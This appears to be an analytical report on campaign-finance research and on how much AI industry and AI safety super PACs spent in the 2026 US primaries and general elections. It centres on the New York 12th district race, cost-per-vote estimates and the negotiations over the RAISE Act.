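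Experiments give an even lower estimate for general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field studies with nine of their own. In a typical study, a campaign contacts randomly selected voters by mail, by phone or on the doorstep, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it didn't contact. In the earlier studies, contact during the last two months of a general election raised the candidate's support by an average of 0.13 points, with a margin of error from −0.29 to 0.55. That is about one voter persuaded in every 800, or one in 175 at the top of that range. The nine new studies, which tested long doorstep canvassing operations, also found an average effect of about zero.

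The television results don't contradict this. Few of the experiments tested television, and those that did had margins of error of about 1.8 points or more, too wide to detect an effect of one point. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that they have less evidence on television and online advertising than on direct contact.

Campaigns now test their ads. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed all 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents, and because the archive is complete, it includes the ads that failed. It was hard to predict which ads would persuade people. A campaign that tests several ads and runs the best one gets more from each dollar, but the gains "principally accrue to campaigns well-financed enough to deploy these ads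 at scale" (reproduced in Berkman Klein Center, *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, 2024). However, the experiments measured survey answers given after watching an ad, and any change in those answers may not last until election day.

### Why primaries should be different

In a general election, most voters can choose by party without learning anything about the candidates. Kalla and Broockman think this explains why campaigns persuade so few of them. By the autumn, voters have heard the arguments they care about, and nearly all of them favour the party they already prefer. In a primary, the candidates all belong to one party, so voters can't choose that way, and an ad or a conversation might be the main thing a voter knows about a candidate.

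The experiments Kalla and Broockman gathered from primaries fit this theory, with an average effect of 4.5 points. But that average comes from seven estimates, three of them from a single study. Its margin of error runs from −1.4 to 10.4 points, which includes zero, although they describe the effect as clear and significant. The largest estimates are the least precise, including one of 42 points for a candidate canvassing in person. The two most precise are also small, at 0.4 points for automated phone calls and 1.4 points for one mail campaign. None of the seven estimates covers television, which takes about 45% of a typical congressional campaign's budget.

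Ballot measures provide better support. Voters deciding on a tax or a sentencing rule have no party label to follow either, and Kalla and Broockman had more than twenty estimates for such votes, averaging 3.2 points with a margin of error from 1.4 to 5.0. The television study also suggests this, since ads had more effect where voters knew less. Campaign spending ought to have an even larger effect in an open House primary with several little-known candidates, but that is an extrapolation, and nobody has used the border method to check it in primaries.

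Observational data cover more than 16,000 House primaries between 1980 and 2020. The top fundraiser usually won, but candidates who raised little or nothing got a larger share of the votes than of the money. In 1,452 of these races, the vote was fairly close even though the fundraising was not. The top fundraiser in those races led the next by an average of 64 percentage points in share of money raised, while the winner led by an average of 13 points in share of votes.

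Heavy spending can also alienate voters in a primary. In a 2020 Republican contest for a Texas House seat, Kathaleen Wall spent $4.1 million, mostly on attack ads, against $346,000 for Troy Nehls, the local sheriff. Nehls won easily, and some voters told a local television station that the ads had turned them against Wall, the Institute for Free Speech reports. Wall had also reportedly moved to the district to run, a disadvantage that advertising could not fix. Flynn faced a similar problem in Oregon.

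### What early money does

Neyman also argued that early money, besides paying for advertising, impresses endorsers and discourages rivals, and there is some evidence for this. In research published in 2017, the political scientist Adam Bonica found that early fundraising strongly predicted who won contested primaries, but not general elections. Candidates who fell behind tended to drop out within 90 days, while those who were ahead won support from professional organisations such as the House Democrats' campaign committee.

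Bonica recognised that donors might simply have given to the likely winners. Effective altruists discussing his work after Flynn's defeat raised the same doubt, and one suggested that early fundraising might show which candidates can attract support rather than help them attract it. Another reader estimated from Bonica's chart that a candidate with Flynn's share of the money, about 90%, should have had roughly an 85% chance of winning, yet Flynn got half as many votes as Andrea Salinas. The reader concluded that a little early money helps a candidate but a very large amount does not.

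A single loss at 85% odds is weak evidence for that conclusion, but the source of Flynn's money is another reason to distrust the prediction. Most of it came from a super PAC, and hardly any of the donations to his campaign came from Oregon, whereas about 80% of the itemised donations to Salinas did. A large total impresses endorsers because raising one normally takes many supporters. They may discount it if they notice that it came from distant donors with a shared cause. This matters for AI safety donors, many of whom live far from the candidates they fund.

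Early advertising, unlike early fundraising, seems to be worth very little. Kalla and Broockman found that contacting voters more than two months before a general election often raised a candidate's support at first, but the gain had disappeared by later surveys. In one experiment, television ads raised support by 5.4 points, but the gain had fallen to about zero when researchers measured again. Early money is therefore most useful to a campaign that can show it to endorsers and save much of it for the final weeks.

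Practitioners agree that timing matters but not on how much. One adviser to political donors says gifts lose half their value after Memorial Day, in late May. Another well-informed person preferred $3,000 in October 2025 to $10,000 in the summer of 2026, after most primaries. Neyman's multiplier of 2 to 2.5 is near the cautious end of these estimates. A large fundraising total also works as a signal only if it is reported before the vote. In the New York race, the last report before the primary covered donations up to 31 March, so later gifts could not add to that signal in time.

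### Direct contributions and super PAC spending

Federal rules require broadcasters to sell candidates airtime at their lowest rate in roughly the last six weeks before a primary. Super PACs don't get this rate, and at the busiest times they pay two to three times as much for the same slots. Some advisers to political donors therefore count a dollar given to a campaign as worth two or three given to a super PAC. Doubling once for the cheaper airtime and again for the signalling value of early money gives the four-to-one ratio that Neyman used.

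A campaign can also spend money on things other than ads. Smith, the Bores volunteer, described a colleague who lost an hour and a half a day because the campaign would not pay for parking near his home, and a design job that didn't get done because nobody would do it well for free. A super PAC can't fix problems like these because it is not allowed to coordinate with the campaign.

A super PAC can spend far more than a candidate's largest donors usually give. A House candidate who raises a substantial sum in an open-seat primary typically has only 28 donors who give the maximum, by Smith's count, for a total of less than $200,000. Even if a super PAC's dollar were worth only a quarter as much as a dollar given early to the campaign, $10 million from a super PAC would match $2.5 million in early contributions. The campaign would need at least 357 donors giving $7,000 each to raise that much.

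### What a vote cost in the Bores race

Neyman and Smith each estimated how many votes a $3,500 contribution would bring Bores. The table converts their figures into dollars per vote. Only some of the estimates include the value of early money as a signal, and including it changes the result a lot.

| Estimate | Includes signalling | Votes per $3,500 | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, October 2025, advertising only | No | 12 | About $290 |
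| Neyman, October 2025, with his launch-day multiplier | Yes | About 29 | About $120 |
| Smith, for launch day | Yes | 25 | $140 |
| Neyman, April 2026 | No | 5 | $700 |
| Smith, June 2026 | No | 4 | $875 |

The two men's estimates nearly agree once they are put on the same basis, but both men supported Bores and wrote for the same community, so this is weaker confirmation than two separate studies would be. Both also estimate that winning a vote late in the race cost much more than the television study found for Senate and governors' races. Manhattan is an expensive place to advertise, and the cost there rose as more money came in.

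Neyman explained his revision in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. Bores had raised somewhat more than Neyman expected and outside groups had spent far more, so an extra ad would reach people who had already seen many. Neyman had also become slightly more sceptical of campaign spending in general. Together these changes cut the value of a donation by a factor of about 2.5. As he had expected all along, the end of the signalling period cut it by roughly the same factor again. But the race still looked close, and he now thought Bores was 1.5 times as likely to finish within a thousand votes of winning. Combining the three factors leaves about a quarter of the original value, so a percentage point of win probability cost around $350,000 in April, up from $85,000 on launch day.

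Smith argues that the returns to extra campaign work hardly diminish. He says a campaign in a district with a thousand blocks can keep adding canvassers, and those at less promising corners win almost as many votes per hour as the rest. He thinks the same is true of donations, at least on the scale that contribution limits allow. The television study also found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high levels of advertising. Spending on the New York race did reach a very high level, though, with super PACs spending $27 million, or about $300 for each of the 90,000 people who usually vote in that primary.

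The two supporters judged the effect of the attack ads differently. Smith met many voters who had absorbed the ads' claims about Bores, including a woman who insisted that a full-page newspaper ad was an article. Neyman thought the attacks had helped Bores on balance by attracting news coverage. Both could be right. Two researchers who compared news coverage with advertising found that a lead in television news mentions was associated with slightly larger gains in county vote share than an equivalent lead in ads, especially in House races.

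### How often a few votes decide a primary

About 2% of open-seat primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer, according to Smith, who excluded California, Washington and Louisiana because their primaries work differently. An extra 100 votes would help a given candidate only if they would otherwise lose by such a margin, which happens in about 1% of these races.

Neyman originally gave Bores a 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than a thousand votes, which looks pessimistic by comparison. But 100 votes is a much smaller share of the total in a primary with 90,000 voters than in one with 20,000, and Smith recommends adjusting for turnout. People with political experience told Smith that the details of a particular race are a better guide than any base rate, but he kept the figure because outsiders can't easily check those details.

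By June, Smith believed that 250 extra votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. At that rate, a thousand votes would raise it by four points, compared with 1.6 in Neyman's first model and about 2.4 after Neyman's April revision. On Smith's figures, raising Bores's chance by one point late in the race cost about $220,000, even though Smith estimated a higher cost per vote than Neyman did.

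### Volunteering

Volunteers can bring in votes without money. Smith estimated that someone good at talking to strangers on the street gains a third of a vote per hour, and someone less good gains a tenth. Canvassers guessed closer to one vote per hour, but Smith lowered their figure because people tell volunteers what they want to hear, and because some would have ended up supporting Bores anyway. At a third of a vote per hour, it takes 750 hours of canvassing to raise the chance of winning by one percentage point.

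Neyman guessed that canvassing or phone calls would gain one vote for every five to ten hours of work, though he called this guess "pretty uninformed". He recommended that people who valued their time at less than $100 an hour volunteer rather than donate, which follows from his April figure of $700 per vote. Neyman and Smith both thought that contacting friends in the district was more productive than approaching strangers. Neyman expected it to gain about a vote an hour, while Smith thought people could often gain two to four votes in their first few hours.

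These numbers come from impressions formed during conversations. Smith relays one case in which a canvasser talked for ten minutes with a woman who had heard mostly bad things about Bores. The canvasser judged that her chance of voting for him had risen from 10% to 60%, but nobody found out how she voted.

Field experiments offer a rough check. In one state, a canvassing organisation ran early experiments to find which voters it could persuade, then focused on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than ordinary targeting. At that rate, a canvasser would need about six conversations an hour to gain a third of a vote an hour. A canvasser could have that many conversations on a busy street, but the calculation assumes that talking to passers-by in a primary works as well as talking to carefully selected voters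 in a general election.

### The Iowa Senate primary

Smith's main evidence that advertising works on a large scale is the 2026 Democratic primary for Senate in Iowa. Zach Wahls led Josh Turek by about 15 points in the polls. A super PAC then spent about $10 million supporting Turek, and around the same time he moved to a 20-point lead in the polls. He won by about 25 points. Smith calculated that the spending had shifted the margin by 75,000 votes, at about $130 per vote. He preferred an estimate of $200 per vote, to allow for other events he didn't know about. These are net votes, so persuading one Wahls supporter to switch to Turek counts as two.

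The calculation attributes nearly the whole swing to the super PAC, but no one can observe the same primary without the ads. Early polls in a contest between little-known candidates often measure name recognition more than settled preference, so Turek might have gained ground anyway once voters started paying attention. The super PAC may also have chosen him because it had reason to expect that. Axios counts Iowa among the races in which money and momentum came together. It also gives different sums, $7.2 million in advertising for Turek's side and $600,000 for Wahls, though its count may leave out some kinds of spending.

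Iowa also stands out because the polls moved so far. At $200 per net vote, Haley Stevens's $47 million advantage in Michigan should have gained her about 234,000 votes, but she lost. Neither result proves whether ads work. A better test would compare Iowa voters on either side of the borders between media markets. If the super PAC bought more airtime in some markets than in others, and the ads worked, Turek should have done better on the side that saw more of them.

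## What happened in the 2026 elections

The two AI networks put money into dozens of races in 2026 but spent heavily against each other in only one, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June. Alex Bores, who had written a state AI law, lost that primary by about four points. On 3 November, a national swing gave Democrats control of the House, and Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had also written state AI laws, won House seats. Both networks have claimed successes and can cite results that support their claims.

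### The Manhattan primary

The district covers central Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Jerry Nadler, first elected to Congress in 1992, was retiring, and eight Democrats ran to replace him. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026) lists four who led in polls, fundraising and press coverage by April: Bores, his State Assembly colleague Micah Lasher, Jack Schlossberg of the Kennedy family, and George Conway, a former Republican known for attacking President Trump.

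Lasher was the establishment's candidate. Nadler endorsed him in February, and Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg also backed him. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* points out that geography also divided the two candidates, since Lasher represented the West Side in the Assembly and Bores represented the East Side.

Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that Bores would be its first target. He "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" at that point (Weigel 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*), and the attention boosted his campaign. Bores's staff later called the ads about his past job at Palantir "one of the most politically inept advertising campaigns in recent memory" in a statement reproduced in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*. By early June, the candidates were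 debating AI regulation in public (Izaguirre 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*).

Some of the help Bores received was awkward for him. Schlossberg suggested on social media that fake accounts were supporting Bores. Politico then found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts promoting Bores, and evidence linking them to the super PAC You Can Push Back, according to The Verge Today. The super PAC, which cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen had set up to support Bores, declined to comment.

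Nathan Calvin of Encode credits the backlash against Leading the Future with lifting Bores from single digits in the polls. He told Axios that the super PAC had said nothing to celebrate Bores's loss, which he took as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the loss. But Bores had other reasons to rise, so nobody can say how much of his gain came from the backlash. He began as a little-known assemblyman in a crowded field, campaigned for eight months, and had far more super PAC money behind him than Leading the Future spent against him.

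The Associated Press called the race for Lasher shortly after 10 p.m. With 85% of the vote counted, he led Bores 39.1% to 35%, and Schlossberg was third with 11%, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). In October, CNBC still reported the result as 39% to 35%.

### Why the totals for Bores differ

Published counts give the same total for spending against Bores but different totals for spending in support of him. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports CNBC's count, which is based on federal filings up to 20 October. NDTV Profit's count appeared in a syndicated report after the November election.

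| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted on his side |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR NEWS | $8.2 million | $13.2 million | Public First's network |
| CNBC | $8.3 million | About $15 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of that network |
| NDTV Profit | $8 million | $15 million | Public First's network |
| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | All safety-minded super PACs |

The $15 million and $19 million figures differ mostly because they include different groups. Rogelberg counts every super PAC on the safety side, so Larsen's group probably accounts for part of the difference. The $13.2 million figure is harder to explain, since it covers the same network as the $15 million figure. It may leave out spending that the network reported late.

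Spending on the contest grew quickly. Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million on attacks when Public First's Democratic arm entered in February with $450,000, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). That figure had reached $5.7 million when Common Dreams published *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*, which drew on a database run by the progressive group Demand Progress. City & State New York (2026) called the primary the most expensive in the city that year and attributed this to super PACs rather than the candidates' own spending.

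These totals leave out $10 million that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent promoting Lasher, the winner, which was more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. Together, the two groups spent about $18 million helping Lasher or hurting Bores, compared with $15 million to $19 million in outside spending for Bores. Outside money was therefore close to even, and the candidate with the endorsements won. This makes the race poor evidence either way about whether AI money can defeat a candidate.

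### How close Bores came

About 90,000 people vote in a typical recent primary in this district. At that turnout, Lasher's lead of 4.1 percentage points equals about 3,700 votes. Bores would have tied him with about 3,700 more votes, or if about 1,850 of Lasher's voters had switched to Bores. A higher turnout would raise both numbers in proportion.

Bores's loss fits Eric Neyman's forecast, which gave him a 20% chance of winning. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was the favourite by election day. Neyman also gave Scott Wiener a 45% chance of winning if Nancy Pelosi retired. She did, and Wiener won. Two races are too few to show whether Neyman's probabilities are accurate, but neither outcome is strong evidence against them.

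The loss was outside the thousand-vote range on which Neyman based his case for an extra donation. No single donor's $7,000 would have changed the result, though a larger group of donors might have. On Neyman's estimates of the votes each gift would bring in, closing the gap would have taken about 130 more donors giving $3,500 on launch day, or about 740 in April. This assumes that each extra gift would have worked as well as the one before and that opponents wouldn't have spent more in response. The second assumption is doubtful, since Leading the Future and Michael Bloomberg both had money in reserve.

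Leading the Future kept the RAISE Act's author out of Congress, but the candidate who won instead had co-sponsored the act. On election night, the winner disavowed both AI camps.

### The other primaries

Leading the Future did well elsewhere in the spring. It spent $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, a former member of Congress from Illinois who was running to return. She won her primary, with additional help from crypto and pro-Israel groups. The group's candidates also won in Georgia and in two Texas districts, according to Transformer's tracker of AI-related election spending. Its clearest failure was the loss of Jesse Jackson Jr., another former member from Illinois, despite $1.4 million in support.

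Public First's network spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina against the progressive challenger Nida Allam. NDTV Profit describes Foushee's win as narrow. If so, this may be the race that AI safety money is most likely to have decided, since even a small effect could have been enough. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so her seat matters more to AI policy than the average seat.

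Rutinel won his Colorado primary a week after Bores lost. AI super PACs had spent only about $1 million to support Rutinel by then, according to The Information.

### November's results

Public First said it had spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. NDTV Profit, which reported both groups' results, said two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, so the group's wins could rise to 43. One was the Mississippi Senate race, where the group backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith.

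Federal filings show less than these totals. By 20 October, CNBC had found about $34 million in reported election spending by Leading the Future's network, and $39 million by all the groups that favour stronger safeguards. Some of the difference will be spending after that date. The rest is probably spending on state races and issue advertising, which the networks' non-profits do not have to report to the FEC in the same way.

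Wiener and Rutinel were Public First's most important winners. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Rutinel made his work on AI laws central to his campaign. After the New York primary, Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the safety side wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". By November it could say that of both Wiener and Rutinel, though their wins don't show that its money was necessary.

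Public First also backed several Republicans who lost. Its Republican arm spent nearly $857,000 supporting Scott Singer in the primary for a House seat in Florida and another $740,000 against one of his rivals. Singer won the nomination, then lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent. Leading the Future had spent about $310,000 on Moskowitz in his own primary. Safety groups spent about five times as much on this seat as industry groups did, but they spent it all on the primary, where it may well have helped Singer win.

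The industry side's most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, which President Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Darline Graham, a Republican, had taken over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. In September, Leading the Future announced a $2 million advertising campaign for Republican Senate candidates in four strongly Republican states, including South Carolina. As Graham's seat began to look vulnerable, a newer super PAC, Building the Future, also supported her. The non-profit Build American AI had announced that super PAC at the end of August, claiming to have $50 million in the bank, according to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026). Graham took 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews.

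Estimates of AI money supporting Graham range from just over $2 million to $4.8 million. The low figure, from Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, covers only American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm. The high figure also includes money from Building the Future.

Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC that Democratic organisers launched in June, spent heavily against Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican whom American Mission supported, and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. Both lost, Gomez to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the group spent $300,000 supporting. UA.News reports that the group spent more than $1 million against Flint and Gomez combined, while the Daily Caller News Foundation reports more than $1 million against each. The group's backers include current and former OpenAI employees and John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen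 Horowitz, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

The table lists the races in which AI groups' money attracted most attention.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8 million against Bores, $15–19 million for him | Bores lost |
| Illinois 2nd, Democratic primary | $1.4 million for Jackson | Jackson lost |
| Illinois 8th, Democratic primary | $1.1 million for Bean | Bean won |
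| North Carolina 4th, Democratic primary | More than $1.6 million for Foushee | Foushee won |
| South Carolina, Senate | Up to $4.8 million for Graham | Graham lost |
| California, Pelosi's seat | $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener | Wiener won |
| Colorado 8th | About $1 million for Rutinel by late June | Rutinel won |
| Florida 25th | $310,000 for Moskowitz, $1.6 million to help Singer | Moskowitz won |

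### How little went to contested seats in November

Both networks mostly stopped spending after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Public First spent nothing on general elections until the last days of October, and had spent only $1.1 million by the 26th. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million, about $2.3 million (31 percent) of it on competitive races. The main one was Graham's, according to HR NEWS's account of the analysis.

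That $2.3 million is close to what American Mission alone spent on Graham, so the analysis may have left out Building the Future, a newer committee. Including its spending of about $2.5 million would raise the contested share from 5 percent to roughly 9 percent. CNBC also found more general-election money on the safety side, $6.9 million by 20 October, probably because it included groups outside Public First's network, such as Guardrails Alliance. Primaries received most of the money by any of these counts.

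Sledge attributes the retreat to public hostility, writing that the industry "dramatically throttled back" once it understood how people felt about AI and data centres. Leading the Future says it held back because money does more in primaries, where it can make candidates known and influence their approach to AI. Research on campaign spending supports this second explanation, and focusing on primaries would have made sense even if AI were popular. But both explanations could be true, and hostility to AI gives a candidate in a close race an extra reason not to want the industry's help.

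### Why win rates mislead

The difference between win rates of 41 out of 48 and 10 out of 17 mostly reflects which candidates the groups chose. For example, a group that backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and eight who have even odds should expect 44 wins out of 48 even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future had slightly fewer, with 41.

The group did choose many near-certain winners. NDTV Profit notes that many of its candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. The group also added candidates late. Scripps News found that it had money in 36 House and Senate races around late September, when nearly all the primaries were over and the winners in safe districts were easy to predict. Adding a likely winner that late improves the group's record without testing whether its support makes a difference.

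For comparison, Citation Needed, Molly White's database of industry donations, lists 20 candidates for Congress who received direct contributions from AI companies and executives but no spending from the super PACs it tracks. Fourteen of them ran in general elections that have been decided. Shortly before the vote, the Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive each race is, considered 11 of the 14 seats solid or likely for the candidate's own party, and all 11 candidates won. It rated one of the other three seats a toss-up and expected the opposing party to win the remaining two, and all three candidates lost. The donors' candidates won 79% of these races, but the ratings alone predicted the winner in every race except the toss-up. The donations, which totaled no more than $150,000 per candidate, are very unlikely to have changed any of the results.

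The same problem arises with older lobbies. The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026) cites a tally in which candidates backed by AIPAC and other pro-Israel groups won 169 of 185 races. But AIPAC and its allies lost the contest they cared most about, the Michigan Senate primary, despite spending close to $30 million to stop Abdul El-Sayed, who is now a senator-elect.

The success rate also depends on which races are counted. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This probably refers to Republicans who received help in the general election, few of whom were in safe seats. It can't be true of all the Republicans the super PACs supported during the year, because a New York Times analysis, summarised in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, had already counted 30 Republicans among the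 beneficiaries of the four main super PACs, and at most 14 of the two networks' candidates lost, including Bores. Before November, the Times had found that the candidates these super PACs supported "almost always won".

The national swing toward Democrats affected the records of both Leading the Future and Public First. Democrats won Senate races in Texas, Maine and South Carolina that would normally have been out of reach or very difficult. Commentators attributed this largely to the war with Iran and to fuel prices, although voters' distrust of AI may have contributed. A swing of that size defeats Republicans in marginal seats regardless of who funds them. It hurt Leading the Future in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and Public First where it had backed Republicans such as Singer. It also helped Democrats on both groups' lists, including Moskowitz and Rutinel. Primary results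 aren't distorted by a swing between parties, because both candidates belong to the same party, but groups can back likely winners there too.

A more informative measure would compare each candidate's result with what forecasters expected before the AI networks spent money on the race, or with the results of similar candidates of the same party whom the networks didn't support. Nobody has published such a comparison, and it would probably be inconclusive because there were only a few contested races.

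Even an accurate count of victories would not show whether the winners support the policies their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose. Public First also ran ads for him, citing his apparent opposition to preemption. Both networks can count his election as a win, but only Public First seems to have got the policy position it wanted. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's largest beneficiaries, said after winning that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom the group supported with nearly $600,000, emphasised innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to its position.

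### How each side reads the year

Brad Carson of Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." He told Politico that Graham's defeat shows "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Graham had called for more data centres in an August debate. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* reports that a Democratic group then used the industry's money against her, in an ad saying that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". But the result is weak evidence of whether voters want rules for frontier AI, because Graham had held the seat for only four months, Republicans were losing across the country, and Andrews's technology platform concerned children's safety online and phones in schools.

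Bores gave a similar account of his own race. He said in his concession speech that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example", and he later told The Intercept that their spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." After November he described an alliance with the worst parts of the industry as "kryptonite for a campaign". His own defeat does not fit that description well, since the industry's spending helped the winner, Lasher. But Lasher had not asked for the help and had rejected the industry as publicly as Bores had.

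Rick Claypool, a research director at the watchdog group Public Citizen, thinks the companies underestimated how much the public despises the building of data centres. That would help explain why the attacks on Bores attracted so much hostile coverage, but not the network's many successes in safe seats, where hardly anyone was paying attention.

Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, focused instead on Congress. He said AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about it, including any "failed candidate," should build a broad coalition. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a critic of the spending, had told Scripps News earlier in the autumn that it was "absolutely working" and would bring results once the new Congress sat. On this view, backing likely winners is a way to gain access to them, and the group's high win rate means it can now call on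 most of the candidates it backed. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that such access is real, but how the group uses it will be clear only when Congress takes up a bill.

Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works at a progressive advocacy group, expects legislators to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of industry money. If he is right, Leading the Future has failed to deter them, even though it beat its first target. But his evidence is the election and the polls, which don't show how legislators behave when lobbyists ask them to weaken a bill.

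### Donors and plans for 2028

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after employees objected to the super PAC's role in the New York race. In an internal message, he wrote that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here". Ron Conway, whom NDTV Profit calls the group's only named Democratic funder, said in mid-October that he would not donate again, and he started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. Without Brockman, the group will depend even more on Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

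Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028. Its network reported $34 million in cash in late October, more than it had spent on all the year's primaries and enough to repeat its campaign against Bores several times. Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose industry-backed candidates. Carson expects AI safety to become a test for politicians of both parties in 2028. Kovacevich said in June that another battle like the one in Manhattan was hard to foresee, partly because AI groups usually support incumbents, and neither side has much reason to attack an incumbent in a safe seat.

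## Whether a few legislators can change AI law, and whether the law would reduce the risk

Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel will enter Congress in January 2027. Their election lowers the risk of catastrophe only if they can change what Congress enacts and the resulting law makes frontier AI safer. Political scientists know a fair amount about what individual legislators achieve, but nobody yet has good evidence on how much frontier AI laws reduce risk.

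### What one member of Congress can do

Elections clearly change how a district's representative votes. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler, 2004) compared House districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Democrat had barely lost. On a 100-point scale of liberal voting, the two groups of representatives differed by about 48 points.

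They then tested whether electoral pressure also changes votes. A party that barely wins a seat is about 48 percentage points more likely to win the next election there than a party that barely loses. If members ignore electoral pressure, voting after that next election should differ between the two groups of districts by 48% of the 48-point gap between the parties, or about 23 points. The actual difference was about 21. This suggests that replacing a legislator changes votes far more than electoral pressure does, at least when all issues are counted together.

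That study compares Democrats with Republicans, but most AI-related campaign money goes to primaries between members of the same party. Alex Bores told Tech Brew that he and his rivals would probably vote similarly, and that none of them was likely to cast the deciding vote on a major bill. He argued that a member with unusual expertise could still introduce bills or push for changes that would not happen otherwise.

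In *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Congress* (2014), Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman measured this other kind of influence by scoring House members on how far their own bills advanced, from introduction through committee and the floor to becoming law, with more weight for important bills. Members of the majority party, committee chairs and long-serving members scored highest. Newcomers therefore usually start well behind, though some do much better than others. Experience in a professional state legislature helped, and the most effective members tended to build their bills around subjects they already knew. Wiener has both advantages and will sit in the majority. Even so, Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world’s congressional pick*, thought it unclear how much power a freshman would have over AI policy.

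The scores cover every subject, so they can't confirm or refute Eric Neyman's guess that Bores would improve Congress's decisions on AI by 2%. A member could be average overall and still matter a great deal on one neglected topic. The scores also leave out bills that a member helps to stop. NDTV Profit points out that stopping or weakening a federal bill is much easier than passing one, because a bill must pass both chambers and survive a possible veto. This helps the industry when it opposes new rules, but it can also help a few committed safety advocates oppose a preemption bill.

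### How the RAISE Act passed and what the governor removed

New York's RAISE Act is the best-documented case of what a champion can do. Bores sponsored it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the State Senate. The bill originally required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers removed both provisions, which were among its strictest, before it reached a vote. Bores's office said existing labour law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

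The Senate passed the bill on 12 June, after the Assembly. *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025) reports that the session ended the following week with dozens of other bills still waiting. That fits Neyman's claim that Bores used up his goodwill with the leaders to get a vote. But Neyman was urging people to fund Bores, and the bill may have got a vote simply because it was popular.

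In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's whole text with California's SB 53, almost word for word. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and Transformer first reported the proposal. The table compares the bill the legislature passed, her opening offer and the result.

| Provision | Legislature, June 2025 | Governor's offer | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
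| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the offer |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | Evidence of increased risk is enough | A definite incident | A reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
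| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

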